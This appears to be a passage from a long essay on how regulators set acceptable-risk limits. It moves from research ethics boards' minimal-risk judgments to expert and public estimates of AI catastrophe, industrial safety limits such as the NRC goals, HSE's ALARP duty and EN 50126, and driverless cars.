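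Some of the stricter verdicts are hard to defend. An allergy skin test seems to qualify as minimal risk under the second half of the federal definition because it is a routine test, yet 70% of chairs put it above minimal risk. *Pediatric Magnetic Resonance Research and the Minimal-Risk Standard* concludes that the physical and psychological risks of an MRI scan don't exceed minimal risk, although the risks of sedation and contrast dye do. If that is right, 44% of the chairs were too strict about the scan.

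It is less clear whether the chairs misjudged the drug dose. Shah and colleagues wrote that a child's car trip across town in rush hour carries about a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. If so, the dose is no more dangerous than an ordinary trip, and the 59% who placed it in the highest category were badly mistaken. But Wendler, who worked on this survey, later published accident figures with other colleagues that put even a riskier trip at about 0.6 deaths per million for children of that age. The dose would then be about 17 times as dangerous as the trip, and the majority's strict judgment looks much more sensible. The researchers were right that chairs needed better data on daily life, but they seem to have lacked good data too.

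### Hypothetical cases and real committees

A board reviews a study differently from a chair answering a stranger's question by telephone. The board reads the full plan, can consult a member who knows the procedure, and may ask for changes. Discussion might bring people with different first impressions to the same verdict. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the chairs' answers may not match their committees' decisions, and that the survey alone cannot show which chairs were wrong.

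Real boards sometimes disagree, however. Levine and colleagues describe a national trial that tested whether swallowing insulin could prevent type 1 diabetes in children at high risk of it. Fourteen boards approved the trial, but another worried that the children might not have a "condition", since they weren't ill yet, in which case the rules would forbid exposing them to more than minimal risk. It also thought that if they did have one, the sugary drink in the screening test would be dangerous. The local investigator pointed out that a child weighing 35 kilograms would swallow 61 grams of glucose, less than in a medium orange drink from McDonald's. The board approved the trial six months after the first submission.

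Meetings may also do less than hoped to correct reviewers' first impressions. *Do IRB meetings follow the Common Rule* reports a study, led by Lidz, of board discussions at ten well-funded academic medical centres. In 57% of the reviews nobody mentioned a comparison of risks and benefits, and in 21% nobody addressed how to minimize the risks. Members may have thought about these matters while reading the papers at home, but they could not resolve disagreements that nobody raised at the meeting.

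A more recent survey found much more agreement, though on an easier question. In *Ranking Research Methodology by Risk*, Kolstoe, Durning and colleagues (2023) asked ethics committee members and researchers to rate 31 types of study from 1 (not at all risky) to 10 (extremely risky). They received 283 responses between November 2020 and January 2021, mostly from Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Committee members and researchers ranked the types of study in a similar order, and so did people in different regions. Early drug trials and treatment studies in psychiatry or clinical psychology ranked as the riskiest.

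People can rank risks in the same order and still disagree about which are acceptable. Two reviewers may both think a drug trial is riskier than a questionnaire, yet one would approve both and the other neither. Kolstoe and colleagues compared the rankings of whole groups, which can match even if the individuals in each group differ widely. They also let respondents pass the survey on to others, so the response rate is unknown.

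### Numbers, readings and values

Reviewers can disagree about a risk because they read the standard differently, care about different things, or don't know the numbers. Each cause calls for a different remedy.

Ignorance probably explains much of the disagreement about skin tests, because few people know how often the test causes a serious reaction or how often an 11-year-old gets seriously hurt on an ordinary day. The board that worried about the glucose drink changed its mind after an investigator supplied a figure. But the chairs in the telephone survey disagreed about the drug dose even though the interviewers told them the exact risk of death and said that the drug had no other side effects. Of the chairs, 37% put the dose in one of the two lower categories and 59% in the highest. Ignorance of the dose's risk can't explain this split. The chairs may have been mistaken about the risks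 of daily life, or they may have disagreed about something else.

Reviewers may disagree because they read the rules differently. The definition doesn't specify whether to compare a single dose with one car trip, a whole day or a month of ordinary life, and the regulations don't say how large a "minor" increase is. Some chairs seem to have used the relative reading. When interviewers asked about a spinal tap for sick children who had already had many, 38% of chairs chose one of the two lower categories, compared with 18% for healthy children, though some may have thought that a child used to the needle would be less frightened, which would be a real difference in risk. Better drafting could remove some of this confusion, but Różyńska finds the phrase "minimal risk" in five provisions of the European Union's clinical trials regulation, apparently with four different meanings.

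Reviewers' values affect how bad they judge a harm to be. Two reviewers could agree on the chance that a questionnaire about sex will upset a child and still disagree about whether that matters more than the pain of a needle. Kolstoe and colleagues found a related disagreement: their respondents split roughly one third to two thirds over whether consent affects risk, and did the same over anonymity. Consent doesn't make a drug less toxic, so someone who thinks it lowers the risk of a drug trial may be counting the wrong done to an unwilling participant as one of the harms.

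### Comparing harms level by level

Rid, Emanuel and Wendler, in *Evaluating the Risks of Clinical Research*, proposed a remedy in 2010. At the time, some boards had as little as eight minutes to review a new study, and they relied mainly on intuition. Under the proposal, a specialist committee would work out a default verdict for each common procedure, and local boards would only check whether their own circumstances called for a different one. The committee would follow four steps, which Rid and colleagues illustrate with the allergy skin test:

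1. List the possible harms. The medical literature suggests six: brief pain, itching, a mild allergic reaction such as hives, a moderate one with asthma symptoms or low blood pressure, a severe one that requires a breathing tube, and death.
2. Place each harm on a scale with seven levels, from negligible to catastrophic.
3. Estimate how likely each harm is.
4. Compare each likelihood with that of an everyday harm at the same level.

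The results for the skin test were as follows, with all figures per 100,000:

| Level of harm | Skin test | Everyday comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Brief pain, about 100,000; itching, about 50,000 | Bruise, about 100,000 |
| Small | Mild reaction, 11 to 30 | Common cold, about 22,000 |
| Moderate | Moderate reaction, 2 to 5 | Broken or dislocated bone in a surfing contest, about 70 |
| Significant | Severe reaction, 2 to 5 | Torn knee ligament at sports practice, about 8 |
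| Catastrophic | Death, about 0 (one reported case) | Death on a riskier car trip, about 0.2 |

The test poses minimal risk because none of its harms is more likely than its everyday counterpart. Only 23% of the chairs in the telephone survey had judged the risk minimal, although they were considering children and these estimates are for adults. A liver biopsy poses more than minimal risk. For example, it perforates the gallbladder in 12 to 22 of every 100,000 patients, more often than sports practice tears a knee ligament.

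The method's main advantage is that reviewers can find out where they disagree. One reviewer may think a severe reaction is more common than the table suggests, and another may think it is worse than a torn ligament, but under the old system both would have just voted no.

But reviewers still have to choose the everyday activities, as Rid and colleagues acknowledge; they used sport and driving only as an illustration. The choice matters because the table takes its fractures from surfing contests and its deaths from car trips, and a child who did neither would have a much safer day. *When Is Social Value Proportionate to Research Risks?* says that any comparison activity must be intuitively acceptable and closely parallel to taking part in the research. Both conditions require judgement, so two committees could follow the four steps correctly and still reach different verdicts.

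### Do unlike harms share a scale?

In 2012, critics of the method objected that unlike harms have no common scale, so no procedure of this kind can produce a verdict by itself. The seven levels do contain some odd neighbours. Rid and colleagues put a month of moderate insomnia on the same level as a simple fracture, and the loss of a finger on the same level as a psychotic episode. One argument that such harms cannot be measured on a single scale goes like this:

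1. Suppose that a month of insomnia and a simple fracture are exactly equally bad.
2. Then a slightly less painful fracture must be better than the insomnia.
3. But many people who cannot say which of the original two is worse still cannot say after this small change.
4. So, at least as these people see it, neither harm is worse and the two are not equal either.

Rid and colleagues can reply that the levels are broad and don't require harms to be exactly equal. They wrote that no number of levels is objectively correct, and that people should judge a scale by how well it serves its purpose. Boards have to compare unlike harms whatever method they use, because daily life rarely includes a reaction to a skin test, and with the scale they make those comparisons openly. When four physicians, a nurse and a philosopher classified the harms independently, they seldom disagreed, and when they did,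 they usually differed by only one level.

This is a good reply to the claim that the scale is useless, but it doesn't show that a committee can rely on the result, because moving a harm by one level can change the verdict. Suppose a reviewer thinks that an allergic reaction requiring a breathing tube is a "major" harm, one level higher than in the table. The everyday comparison for that level is losing a finger during a working day in a service job, which happens to about 0.008 in 100,000 people. The skin test would go from passing comfortably to exceeding the limit by a factor of at least 250. The figures also imply that the acceptable risk of death in research is 25 times as high as the acceptable risk of losing a finger. This absurd result arises only because the two comparisons come from different activities.

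A committee could remove the absurdity by comparing the chances of harm at or above a given level of severity. But the reclassified reaction would still be about ten times too likely. The critics recommended that committees use such figures to inform their deliberation about the verdict. That seems right, even though it brings back some of the inconsistency the method was meant to remove.

### Expert estimates of catastrophe from AI

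Experts on AI disagree by much more than one level. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

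Groups surveyed more recently have given higher figures. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from the AI safety and existential risk communities gave a median of 25% for such an outcome before 2100. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% among attendees of an event at Harvard University, surveyed before it began. The attendees had chosen to come to a discussion of the danger, and the organizers had changed the question slightly, so the result is weak evidence about expert opinion. But it shows how easily someone could get a preferred answer by choosing whom to ask. A regulator who chose reviewers from the more worried groups would probably reject systems that a panel of typical AI researchers might pass.

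Experts disagree so widely about the danger from AI that their estimates fall on both sides of any plausible limit. If the limit were the driver's risk, about 1% over a century, an expert who puts the danger at 0% would think the industry well within it, while one who puts it at 70% would think the industry far over it.

Some of this spread may come from different readings of the question. The 2023 question gave no time frame, so one researcher may have had the next thirty years in mind and another the next thousand. It is also unclear what counts as disempowerment. If AI systems ran the world and everyone lived long, comfortable lives, some people would call that a catastrophe and others a success. A researcher's answer can therefore reflect their values as well as their forecast.

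Agreement would not prove the estimates right, either. Kauk also put the question to 241 large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of the models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Review boards could similarly become consistent by all copying one board's mistakes.

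### Estimating AI risk one step at a time

A regulator can ask experts about each step that leads to a harm, instead of asking for one number for the whole catastrophe. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out such a method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* and developed it on cyberattacks. They begin with a scenario, such as a criminal group attacking a certain kind of company. They then estimate how many groups would try, how many times a year each would try, how likely the attack is to succeed at each stage, and how much damage a successful attack would do.

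They first make these estimates for a world in which attackers use little or no AI, relying on past incidents where they can. To find the marginal risk, they ask experts how the numbers would change if attackers had an AI model of a given ability, defined by the hardest task the model can reliably solve in a standard test. For example, an expert might estimate how likely a criminal group is to develop a piece of malware with the help of a model that can solve one particular coding task but nothing harder.

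The experts answer alone, discuss their answers as a group, and then answer again. For each quantity, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value falls in that range. A computer draws values from these ranges many times and combines them into a spread of possible yearly damage. Each draw uses values from only one expert, so differences between experts remain visible in the result.

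Small differences between experts' estimates can quickly compound into large ones. If an attack has five stages and one expert gives each a 50% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. An expert who gives each stage 70% gets about 17%, more than five times as much. Either estimate would seem reasonable for a single stage, but the two experts might disagree about whether the overall risk is acceptable.

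Murray and colleagues also checked whether an expert reviewer would notice wrong probabilities. They sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities from the version without AI, each with a written rationale. They had falsified three of the probabilities and their rationales. The expert argued that all three were wrong. Murray and colleagues conclude that the process works as planned, at least for cyberattacks.

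Planting false estimates is a clever check, and review boards could adapt it by planting an error in a practice protocol. The strength of the evidence depends on how many of the nine genuine estimates the expert also objected to. Someone who picked three of the twelve estimates at random would find all three false ones only once in 220 tries, but someone who picked six at random would find them about once in 11. The check also involved only one expert and a subject with plenty of past cases. It suggests that a knowledgeable person can spot a planted mistake about ordinary cybercrime, but two such people might still give different estimates of their own, and there are no past cases of human extinction to check estimates against.

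### How far better numbers would help

Better numbers would remove part of the inconsistency, possibly a large part for some AI risks. Cyberattacks happen often enough for experts to compare forecasts with results. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts ten times as much damage and yearly losses don't change, the model needs correcting. Reviewers who regularly get such feedback should agree more, but for an event that can happen only once, the feedback comes too late.

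Reviewers who agree about the numbers could still disagree about whether a risk is acceptable, as the chairs did over the drug dose. Suppose every expert accepted that an AI system would add a 1 in 100,000 yearly risk of death for each person, through the chance of a pandemic that would kill millions. One reviewer might approve the system because a year of driving is about ten times as dangerous. Another might compare the added risk with the risk of a pandemic without AI. A third might accept both comparisons and still think that killing millions at once is much worse than the same expected number of scattered deaths.

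The lack of a common scale for harms is a problem here too. Murray and colleagues measure the harm from cyberattacks in dollars, which works well for stolen money. But a regulator deciding whether an AI system's risks are acceptable overall would have to compare financial losses, deaths and a loss of human control over AI. Computer security experts have no special authority on how to weigh these harms against each other.

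A regulator could at least divide the judgment between experts and a public body, instead of asking each reviewer for a single verdict. The experts would estimate likelihoods, so their disagreements would be about evidence. The public body would decide beforehand which baseline to use, over what period, and how much worse a shared disaster is than scattered deaths. People would still argue about those decisions, but the same decisions would apply to every company, regardless of who reviewed it.

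## Safety limits from everyday risk in other industries, and surveys of what people accept

Regulators of dangerous industries have for decades had to decide how much risk a company may impose on the public. Several began with figures on ordinary risk, but none relied on those figures alone. The idea that such figures could be enough to set the limit comes largely from the American engineer Chauncey Starr, who published *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* in the journal *Science* in 1969. Starr tried to work out how safe a new technology had to be by looking at what people already did, rather than by asking them.

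### Reading acceptable risk from behaviour

Starr's reasoning went roughly like this:

1. Over many years, society adjusts its activities by trial and error.
2. The present balance of risk and benefit in a familiar activity is therefore close to one that society finds acceptable.
3. So accident records and economic data show how much risk people will accept for a given benefit.

He measured risk in deaths per hour of exposure and benefit in money. For a voluntary activity such as skiing, the benefit was what an average participant spent on it. For an involuntary one such as living with electric power, it was how much the activity added to a person's income.

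In Starr's comparison, accepted risk seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could carry about eight times the risk. He also found that people accepted about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones with similar benefits. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020), a review of safety limits around the world, turns this finding into a rule that an acceptable involuntary risk should be at least 1,000 times smaller than an acceptable voluntary one.

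If we count driving as voluntary, the rule implies that the risk of commuting is too high a limit for AI. The average American's road risk is about 108 in a million a year, and the rule would let a company impose only a thousandth of that, or about 1 in 9 million. This rule is the best-known attempt to infer acceptable risk from behaviour.

Starr's second premise is hard to believe, though. In 1969 about 26 in every 100,000 Americans died on the roads, roughly two and a half times the present rate. By Starr's reasoning that level was about right, yet Americans later demanded seat belts, better cars and stricter drink-driving laws.

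### A thousandth of ordinary risk near nuclear plants

In 1983, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set safety goals for nuclear power, based on the principle that a nuclear plant should not add significantly to the risks people already face. The NRC set a numerical limit for two kinds of death. The risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from running the plant should be at most 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

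According to the Federal Railroad Administration, an American's yearly risk of dying in an accident was then about 5 in 10,000, which gave a limit of 5 in 10 million. We can redo the sum with recent figures. About 200,000 Americans a year now die in accidents and about 620,000 die of cancer, out of a population of 340 million:

Accidents: 200,000 / 340,000,000 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0000006, or about 1 in 1.7 million a year.

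Cancer: 620,000 / 340,000,000 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0000018, or about 1 in 550,000 a year.

The accident limit is about as large as an average American's road risk over two days.

The recalculated accident limit is looser than the original 1 in 2 million because Americans have become more likely to die in accidents. Many of those deaths are drug overdoses, which official statistics mostly count as accidents. It would be strange to let reactors become more dangerous because of an overdose epidemic. The nuclear industry avoids this by still using the limits calculated from 1980s death rates, but those limits no longer follow ordinary risk.

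The NRC also had to say whose risk counts. Koessler and colleagues report that the 1983 goals applied the accident limit to people within 1 mile of the plant and the cancer limit to people within 50 miles. The final version, in 1986, reduced the 50 miles to 10. The distance affects the average risk. If a plant endangered only its nearest neighbours, including a large city 40 miles away would make the average look tiny. Regulators of frontier AI couldn't set such a boundary because, as Koessler and colleagues point out, companies offer their systems worldwide and the harm could occur anywhere.

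Another of the goals is that nuclear power's risks to society should be comparable to or lower than those of other viable ways of generating electricity, such as burning coal. This is closer to Hansson's advice to compare the options in a decision, because a country that doesn't build a nuclear plant will probably get its electricity from another source.

Engineers can't easily measure a one-in-two-million risk to a neighbour, so the NRC also aims to keep the yearly chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000. Finland and France require it to be below 1 in 100,000. Core damage may not hurt anyone outside the plant, but it is an early step towards many accidents that would, so its probability serves as a stand-in for the risk to the public, much as capability thresholds do for AI.

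None of these figures directly limits how many people a single accident may kill. A plant could meet both health goals and still have a very small chance of causing a disaster, because the goals concern average risks.

### The British duty to keep reducing risk

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses two limits to divide risks into three bands. It developed them for nuclear power stations in the 1980s and later extended them to other industries. For the public, the limits are still the nuclear ones, a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in a million chance of death per year. When a risk falls between these limits, the company must make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

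Under ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), a company must keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a chemical plant exposes each of 10,000 neighbours to a 1 in 100,000 risk of death each year, so that on average one dies every ten years. A safeguard that halved the risk would save one life every 20 years. If it cost £50,000 a year, or £1 million for each life saved, the company would almost certainly have to install it. If it cost £100 million a year, or £2 billion for each life saved, the company could reasonably refuse.

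Koessler and colleagues cite HSE as a regulator that considered the risks of common activities such as driving. In the late 1980s, about 5,000 people a year died on Britain's roads, or roughly 1 in 11,000 of the population, which was very close to HSE's upper limit of 1 in 10,000. Road deaths have since fallen to about 1,600 a year, or roughly 1 in 42,000, but the limit has not changed, so it is now about four times the risk of dying on the roads.

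This would be a serious fault if companies could stop at the upper limit, but ALARP makes the exact number less important. The US minimal-risk standard puts a study no more dangerous than daily life in the lowest category of risk, but the British system puts a risk equal to that of driving in the middle band, where the company must still show that it can't reasonably reduce it further. An AI developer held to ALARP would therefore have to discuss its safeguards and what they cost, even if its system posed no more risk to a person than driving does.

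Critics of ALARP call it vague and say it encourages harmful risk aversion and stifles innovation. It is vague, since reasonable people can disagree about when a cost becomes grossly disproportionate. But a regulator who drops ALARP and keeps only the upper limit gives companies no reason to prevent deaths they could prevent cheaply.

HSE has a separate limit for large accidents. Since 2001 it has treated a yearly chance above 1 in 5,000 of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable. To see why this is needed, imagine a plant with a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of killing 50 of its 10,000 neighbours. If all of them are equally exposed, each neighbour's risk is

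1/5,000 × 50/10,000 = 1 in a million.

That is as low as the level HSE regards as broadly acceptable for one person, but the plant is at the limit for large accidents.

The International Maritime Organization's guidelines for shipping similarly say that limits on individual risk should be substantially below the total accident risk of daily life. Their example limits are 1 in 1,000 a year for a ship's crew and 1 in 10,000 a year for people on shore, with limits ten times stricter for new ships. The tenfold difference between the two groups is a rough allowance for voluntariness, since crew members choose the work and get paid for it. This allowance is far smaller than Starr's factor of a thousand.

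### The railway rule based on children's death rates

The European railway standard EN 50126 describes several ways to set a limit. One of them, minimum endogenous mortality, starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die. In rich countries this is children between about 5 and 15, and the standard puts their rate at 2 in 10,000 a year. That is about a fortieth of the average American's risk of death from all causes. Choosing the safest group avoids much of the relativity objection, because a railway can't justify a higher risk by pointing out that its passengers are old or live in a dangerous town.

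The rule doesn't let a railway double the risk to a child. It assumes that a person may face the dangers of about 20 technical systems at once, and gives each system a twentieth of the baseline:

2/10,000 × 1/20 = 1 in 100,000 a year.

For accidents that could kill more than about 100 people, the permitted risk falls further.

Dividing the allowance is a sensible way to stop many companies from each claiming all of it, but the result depends on what counts as a system. If every new AI model counted as a separate system, a company could get a larger total allowance by releasing more models. American rules on rocket launches dealt with a similar problem. Koessler and colleagues describe how the rules used to set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: flying debris, toxic gas and the blast. Regulators replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which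 left the total about the same but made it explicit.

The child death rate in the standard is also out of date. In much of Europe the rate has fallen to about half that figure, so a regulator who recalculated the limit would have to halve it. As with American accidents and British roads, the everyday figure helped someone choose a reasonable limit at the time, but there is no good reason for the limit to change automatically whenever the figure does.

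### Separate limits for large accidents

Societal risk limits apply to accidents as a whole, whoever the victims are. Regulators usually draw them as a line on a graph. For each number of deaths N, the line gives the highest acceptable yearly frequency, F, of accidents that kill N or more people. An analyst calculates these frequencies for a proposed plant or railway route and checks that they stay below the line.

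The formulas differ a great deal between countries. The table uses those that the Federal Railroad Administration collected:

| Rule | Formula for F | 10 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| British transport of dangerous goods, intolerable above | 0.1 / N | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| British transport of dangerous goods, negligible below | 0.0001 / N | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
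| Dutch fixed plants, upper limit | 0.001 / N² | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |
| Swiss plants and road tunnels, negligible below | 0.00001 / N² | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 billion |

Under the British formulas, an accident that kills 100 times as many people must be 100 times less likely, while under the Dutch and Swiss ones it must be 10,000 times less likely. The Dutch and Swiss formulas square the number of deaths to reflect a special aversion to disasters. Many people think one crash that kills ten is worse than ten crashes that kill one person each, and a government that agrees will want a steeper line.

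Koessler and colleagues report that accepted yearly odds of 1,000 deaths range from 1 in a million in Britain to 1 in 100 billion in Switzerland. The British formula in the table gives 1 in 10 million instead, which still leaves a factor of 10,000 between the two countries. Some of the gap arises because the British rule covers the communities near a road, railway or port, while the Swiss rule can apply to just 100 metres of tunnel. A tunnel a kilometre long may therefore have ten such allowances, but that explains only a factor of ten. The rest suggests that rich, careful countries with good engineers do not agree on how much risk of disaster is acceptable. The Federal Railroad Administration likewise writes that "the acceptability of an absolute level of risk is a subjective judgement."

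Its review also explains how a badly chosen unit can make a limit ineffective. The Dutch rule for transporting dangerous goods sets a limit for each kilometre and tests only the most dangerous kilometre of the route. If a 10-kilometre route and a 500-kilometre route have the same risk per kilometre, they both pass or both fail, though the longer one is likely to kill 50 times as many people. A company could lower its average risk per kilometre by detouring through empty country. The review therefore recommends adding up the risk over the whole route. A limit on the risk from each AI release would have the same weakness as a limit on each kilometre.

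The same review adapts an existing rule to a new danger. An American standard for natural gas plants allows much less risk to schools, hospitals and prisons than to other places, partly because their occupants can't leave quickly. Nobody has time to leave if a gas train derails, so the review recommends that regulators automatically accept a risk to anybody from gas trains only if it is low enough for a hospital. By that reasoning, a regulator would have to treat everyone as vulnerable to an AI-enabled pandemic that spread before people knew about it.

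### Stretching the Dutch rule to the whole world

These limits were made for explosions and gas leaks. Still, it is natural to ask what they would imply for a catastrophe that killed all 8.2 billion people alive. The Dutch rule can also be written as a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000, divided by N squared, for an accident that kills 10N people. Killing everyone means that N is 820 million, so the limit is

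(1/100,000) / 820,000,000² ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻²³ a year.

A risk of that size would add up to a chance of about 1 in 5 trillion over the present age of the universe.

The first of several reasons to distrust this number is that nobody designed the rule for such a case. Some governments don't apply such a rule even to much smaller disasters. Hong Kong and Belgium don't permit plants that could kill more than 1,000 people, however unlikely that is. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) found that all five industries it examined, including nuclear power and aviation, similarly combine firm guarantees against some events with limits on the probability of the rest.

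The result also depends on whether the formula divides by the number of deaths, as the looser British line does, or by its square, as the Dutch one does. For ten deaths, the British line allows 1,000 times the Dutch frequency. For the death of everyone, it allows a frequency of 1 in 82 billion a year, which is 820 billion times the Dutch figure. Officials chose between the two formulas with chemical plants in mind, not human extinction.

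No safety analysis could show that a complex system meets a limit of 10⁻²³, because the chance of a mistake in the analysis would be far larger. The Dutch rule also covers only the risk that an activity adds. Suppose a system for deflecting asteroids had a one-in-a-trillion chance each year of accidentally sending one towards Earth. It would fail the rule by a factor of tens of billions, even if it removed a much greater danger.

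These doubts don't change the direction of the lines in the table, which all require larger disasters to be less likely. Even the loosest line, extended to the whole population, is about 8 million times stricter than the 1 in 10,000 risk that an American driver faces. Anyone who applies the driver's figure to a shared catastrophe has to explain why the number of victims shouldn't matter.

Physicists have faced a version of this problem. Around 2000, some people worried that a new particle collider at Brookhaven in New York might create a "killer strangelet", a speck of exotic matter that would convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. Most physicists thought the theoretical arguments against this were convincing. Two groups also argued that the danger can't be very high, because cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years and the Moon and the stars are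 still there.

*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) examined how low these observations showed the risk of a collider catastrophe to be. One group's main result was that the chance of disaster over the collider's ten-year life was below 1 in 50 million, which it called a "safe and stringent" bound. Kent multiplied this bound by the world population of about 6 billion and got 120 expected deaths. The other group initially said that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left a comfortable margin of error, but withdrew such remarks after Kent objected.

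These were upper bounds, so the real danger could have been far lower or zero. Kent objects that the physicists calculated a number first and then declared it small enough, but doesn't argue that the collider was unsafe. Kent worked out that consistency with existing policy on radiation hazards would require a yearly catastrophe risk of no more than about 10⁻¹⁵, even if the lives of future generations were given no weight. That figure is as open to dispute as the Dutch one. But Kent sensibly recommends that people agree on the acceptable risk well before an experiment, with help from experts who have no stake in it.

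### Asking people instead of watching them

Researchers can also use psychological surveys to find out which risks people accept, as Otway and Cohen observed in *Revealed Preferences* (1975), a comment on Starr's work. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues did so in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), which tested Starr's assumption that present risks are roughly the ones society wants.

The researchers gave 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, questionnaires about 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, smoking, surgery, vaccinations, motor vehicles and nuclear power. Participants numerically rated the items' risks or benefits to society. They also said whether each item's present risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the item would have to be. They could also say that an item would still be acceptable if it were riskier.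 The researchers explained that an acceptable risk need not be ideal, only low enough that more safety would not be worth what it would take to achieve.

Nuclear power and motor vehicles received the highest risk ratings. Participants generally thought that present risks were too high, and their ratings of an activity's risk had little relationship to their ratings of its benefit. If society had already found the right balance, as Starr supposed, the riskier activities should have been the more beneficial ones. The levels of risk that participants called acceptable did rise with benefit. Starr therefore seems to have been right that people will accept more risk for more benefit, but wrong to assume that present risks are already at the levels people accept.

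The result supports Hansson's point about the commuter, who may drive to work every morning and still want the roads to be much safer.

Participants also rated each risk on nine features, such as whether people take it voluntarily, whether they can control it, how new it is, how well science understands it and whether it can kill many people at once. These features tended to go together, and two factors, roughly how unfamiliar a risk is and how much people dread it, explained most of the differences. The factors helped predict how much risk participants would accept for a given benefit. Starr's contrast between voluntary and involuntary risks may therefore partly reflect other features. For example, living near a nuclear plant is less voluntary than skiing, but the danger is also newer, harder to understand and able to kill far more people.

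Seventy-six members of a civic group are a poor sample of the country, and people can say on a questionnaire that something should be ten times safer without giving anything up. But when researchers repeated the study almost 40 years later with a more diverse group of Americans, people ranked the risks in nearly the same order. Dread mattered even more than before, and it was more closely connected with whether people had chosen the risk and could control it. Catastrophic risks from frontier AI are new, hard to understand and mostly beyond the control of the people who would suffer from them. If the pattern holds, people will want those risks to be much lower than the risk of driving.

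### What the public says about AI catastrophe

Most polls about AI don't ask how much risk people would accept. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an American advocacy organisation, reports that 86% of respondents support a guaranteed off switch for AI and that 74% expect AI to become a more important political issue. Someone could give both answers whether they would accept a 5% chance of catastrophe or reject even a one-in-a-billion chance.

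Polls that ask how likely a catastrophe is don't show what risk people would accept either. When researchers asked Americans in 2023 for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the most common answer was around 1%, but the researchers estimated that half the public would say 15% or more. Someone who thinks the chance is 15% may find it horrifying or may think the risk is worth taking. To find out which, a survey has to state a probability and a benefit, and ask whether the person would accept that risk for that benefit.

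*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of 933 Australians. Half of them would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending human life by 20 years. 80% supported delaying advanced AI by ten years if this would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and most supported even a 50-year delay.

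The first answer is striking because the offer is so generous. Suppose a woman expects to live another 40 years and cares only about the length of her own life. A 1% chance of immediate death would shorten her life by 0.4 years on average, and in return she would gain 20 years, so she should accept. The answer doesn't show why people refused. They may have cared about more than their own survival, such as their children or the future of humanity. They may also have doubted that the benefits would arrive, or thought that nobody is entitled to make such a bargain for everyone else.

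The answers also don't establish a limit. Those who refused 1% might have accepted 0.1% or refused any risk, and about half of the respondents were apparently not ruling out 1%. Support for the delay shows that people would wait a long time for a large reduction in danger, but not that they would be content with the remaining 0.5%, a 1 in 200 chance of catastrophe. In both questions, people had to take the stated probabilities as given, although experts disagree widely about them.

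The same survey found that 94% of Australians expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel puts the risk of death on a commercial flight at 1 in 30 million, with about 150 deaths a year, and says that forecasters' estimates of AI risk are at least 4,000 times higher. The lowest estimate is equivalent to five Boeing Dreamliners crashing every day, which would kill nearly 550,000 people a year at about 300 per plane.

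The comparison helps people picture a large number, but it spreads a possible catastrophe over the years as if it were a steady series of crashes. It also isn't clear what aviation safety would mean for AI, which has no flights. US aviation rules say that failures which would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of at most 1 in a billion per flight-hour. If someone applied this to AI by allowing a 1 in a billion chance of human extinction every hour, the yearly risk would be

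8,760 × 1/1,000,000,000 ≈ 1 in 114,000.

That would mean an expected 72,000 deaths a year, hundreds of times Noetel's figure for aviation. Few of the 94% are likely to have had this in mind. They were probably saying that AI should be very safe and that somebody should check, which is reasonable, but a regulator can't get a numerical limit from it.

A better survey would offer the same benefit at several levels of risk, such as 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, to find the level at which people change their minds. Even then, the answers for the lowest risks might not be meaningful. *Risk within reason*, an article on how people and governments handle danger, notes that people have great difficulty telling a risk of 1 in 10 million from one of 1 in 100,000, though the second is 100 times as large. Regulators set most limits for involuntary risks in or near that range.

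## Driverless cars measured against human drivers

Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several American cities, where someone who drives to work could let an AI system drive instead. The system does the same job as a human driver on the same streets, and its mistakes hurt people in the same ways. For most other AI risks, driving is only an analogy. So if the risks of everyday life can set the limit for any kind of AI, they should be able to set it for driverless cars.

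### Careful drivers and average drivers

Section 2 of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, *Statement of safety principles*, requires the transport secretary to prepare principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must be designed to ensure that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers.

In June 2026 the Department for Transport consulted on a draft. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the consultation document, explains that careful and competent drivers are safer than average ones because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. It says developers who compare their cars with human drivers should use data on drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". This standard resembles the absolute reading of minimal risk, which takes healthy children in safe homes as the standard for everyone.

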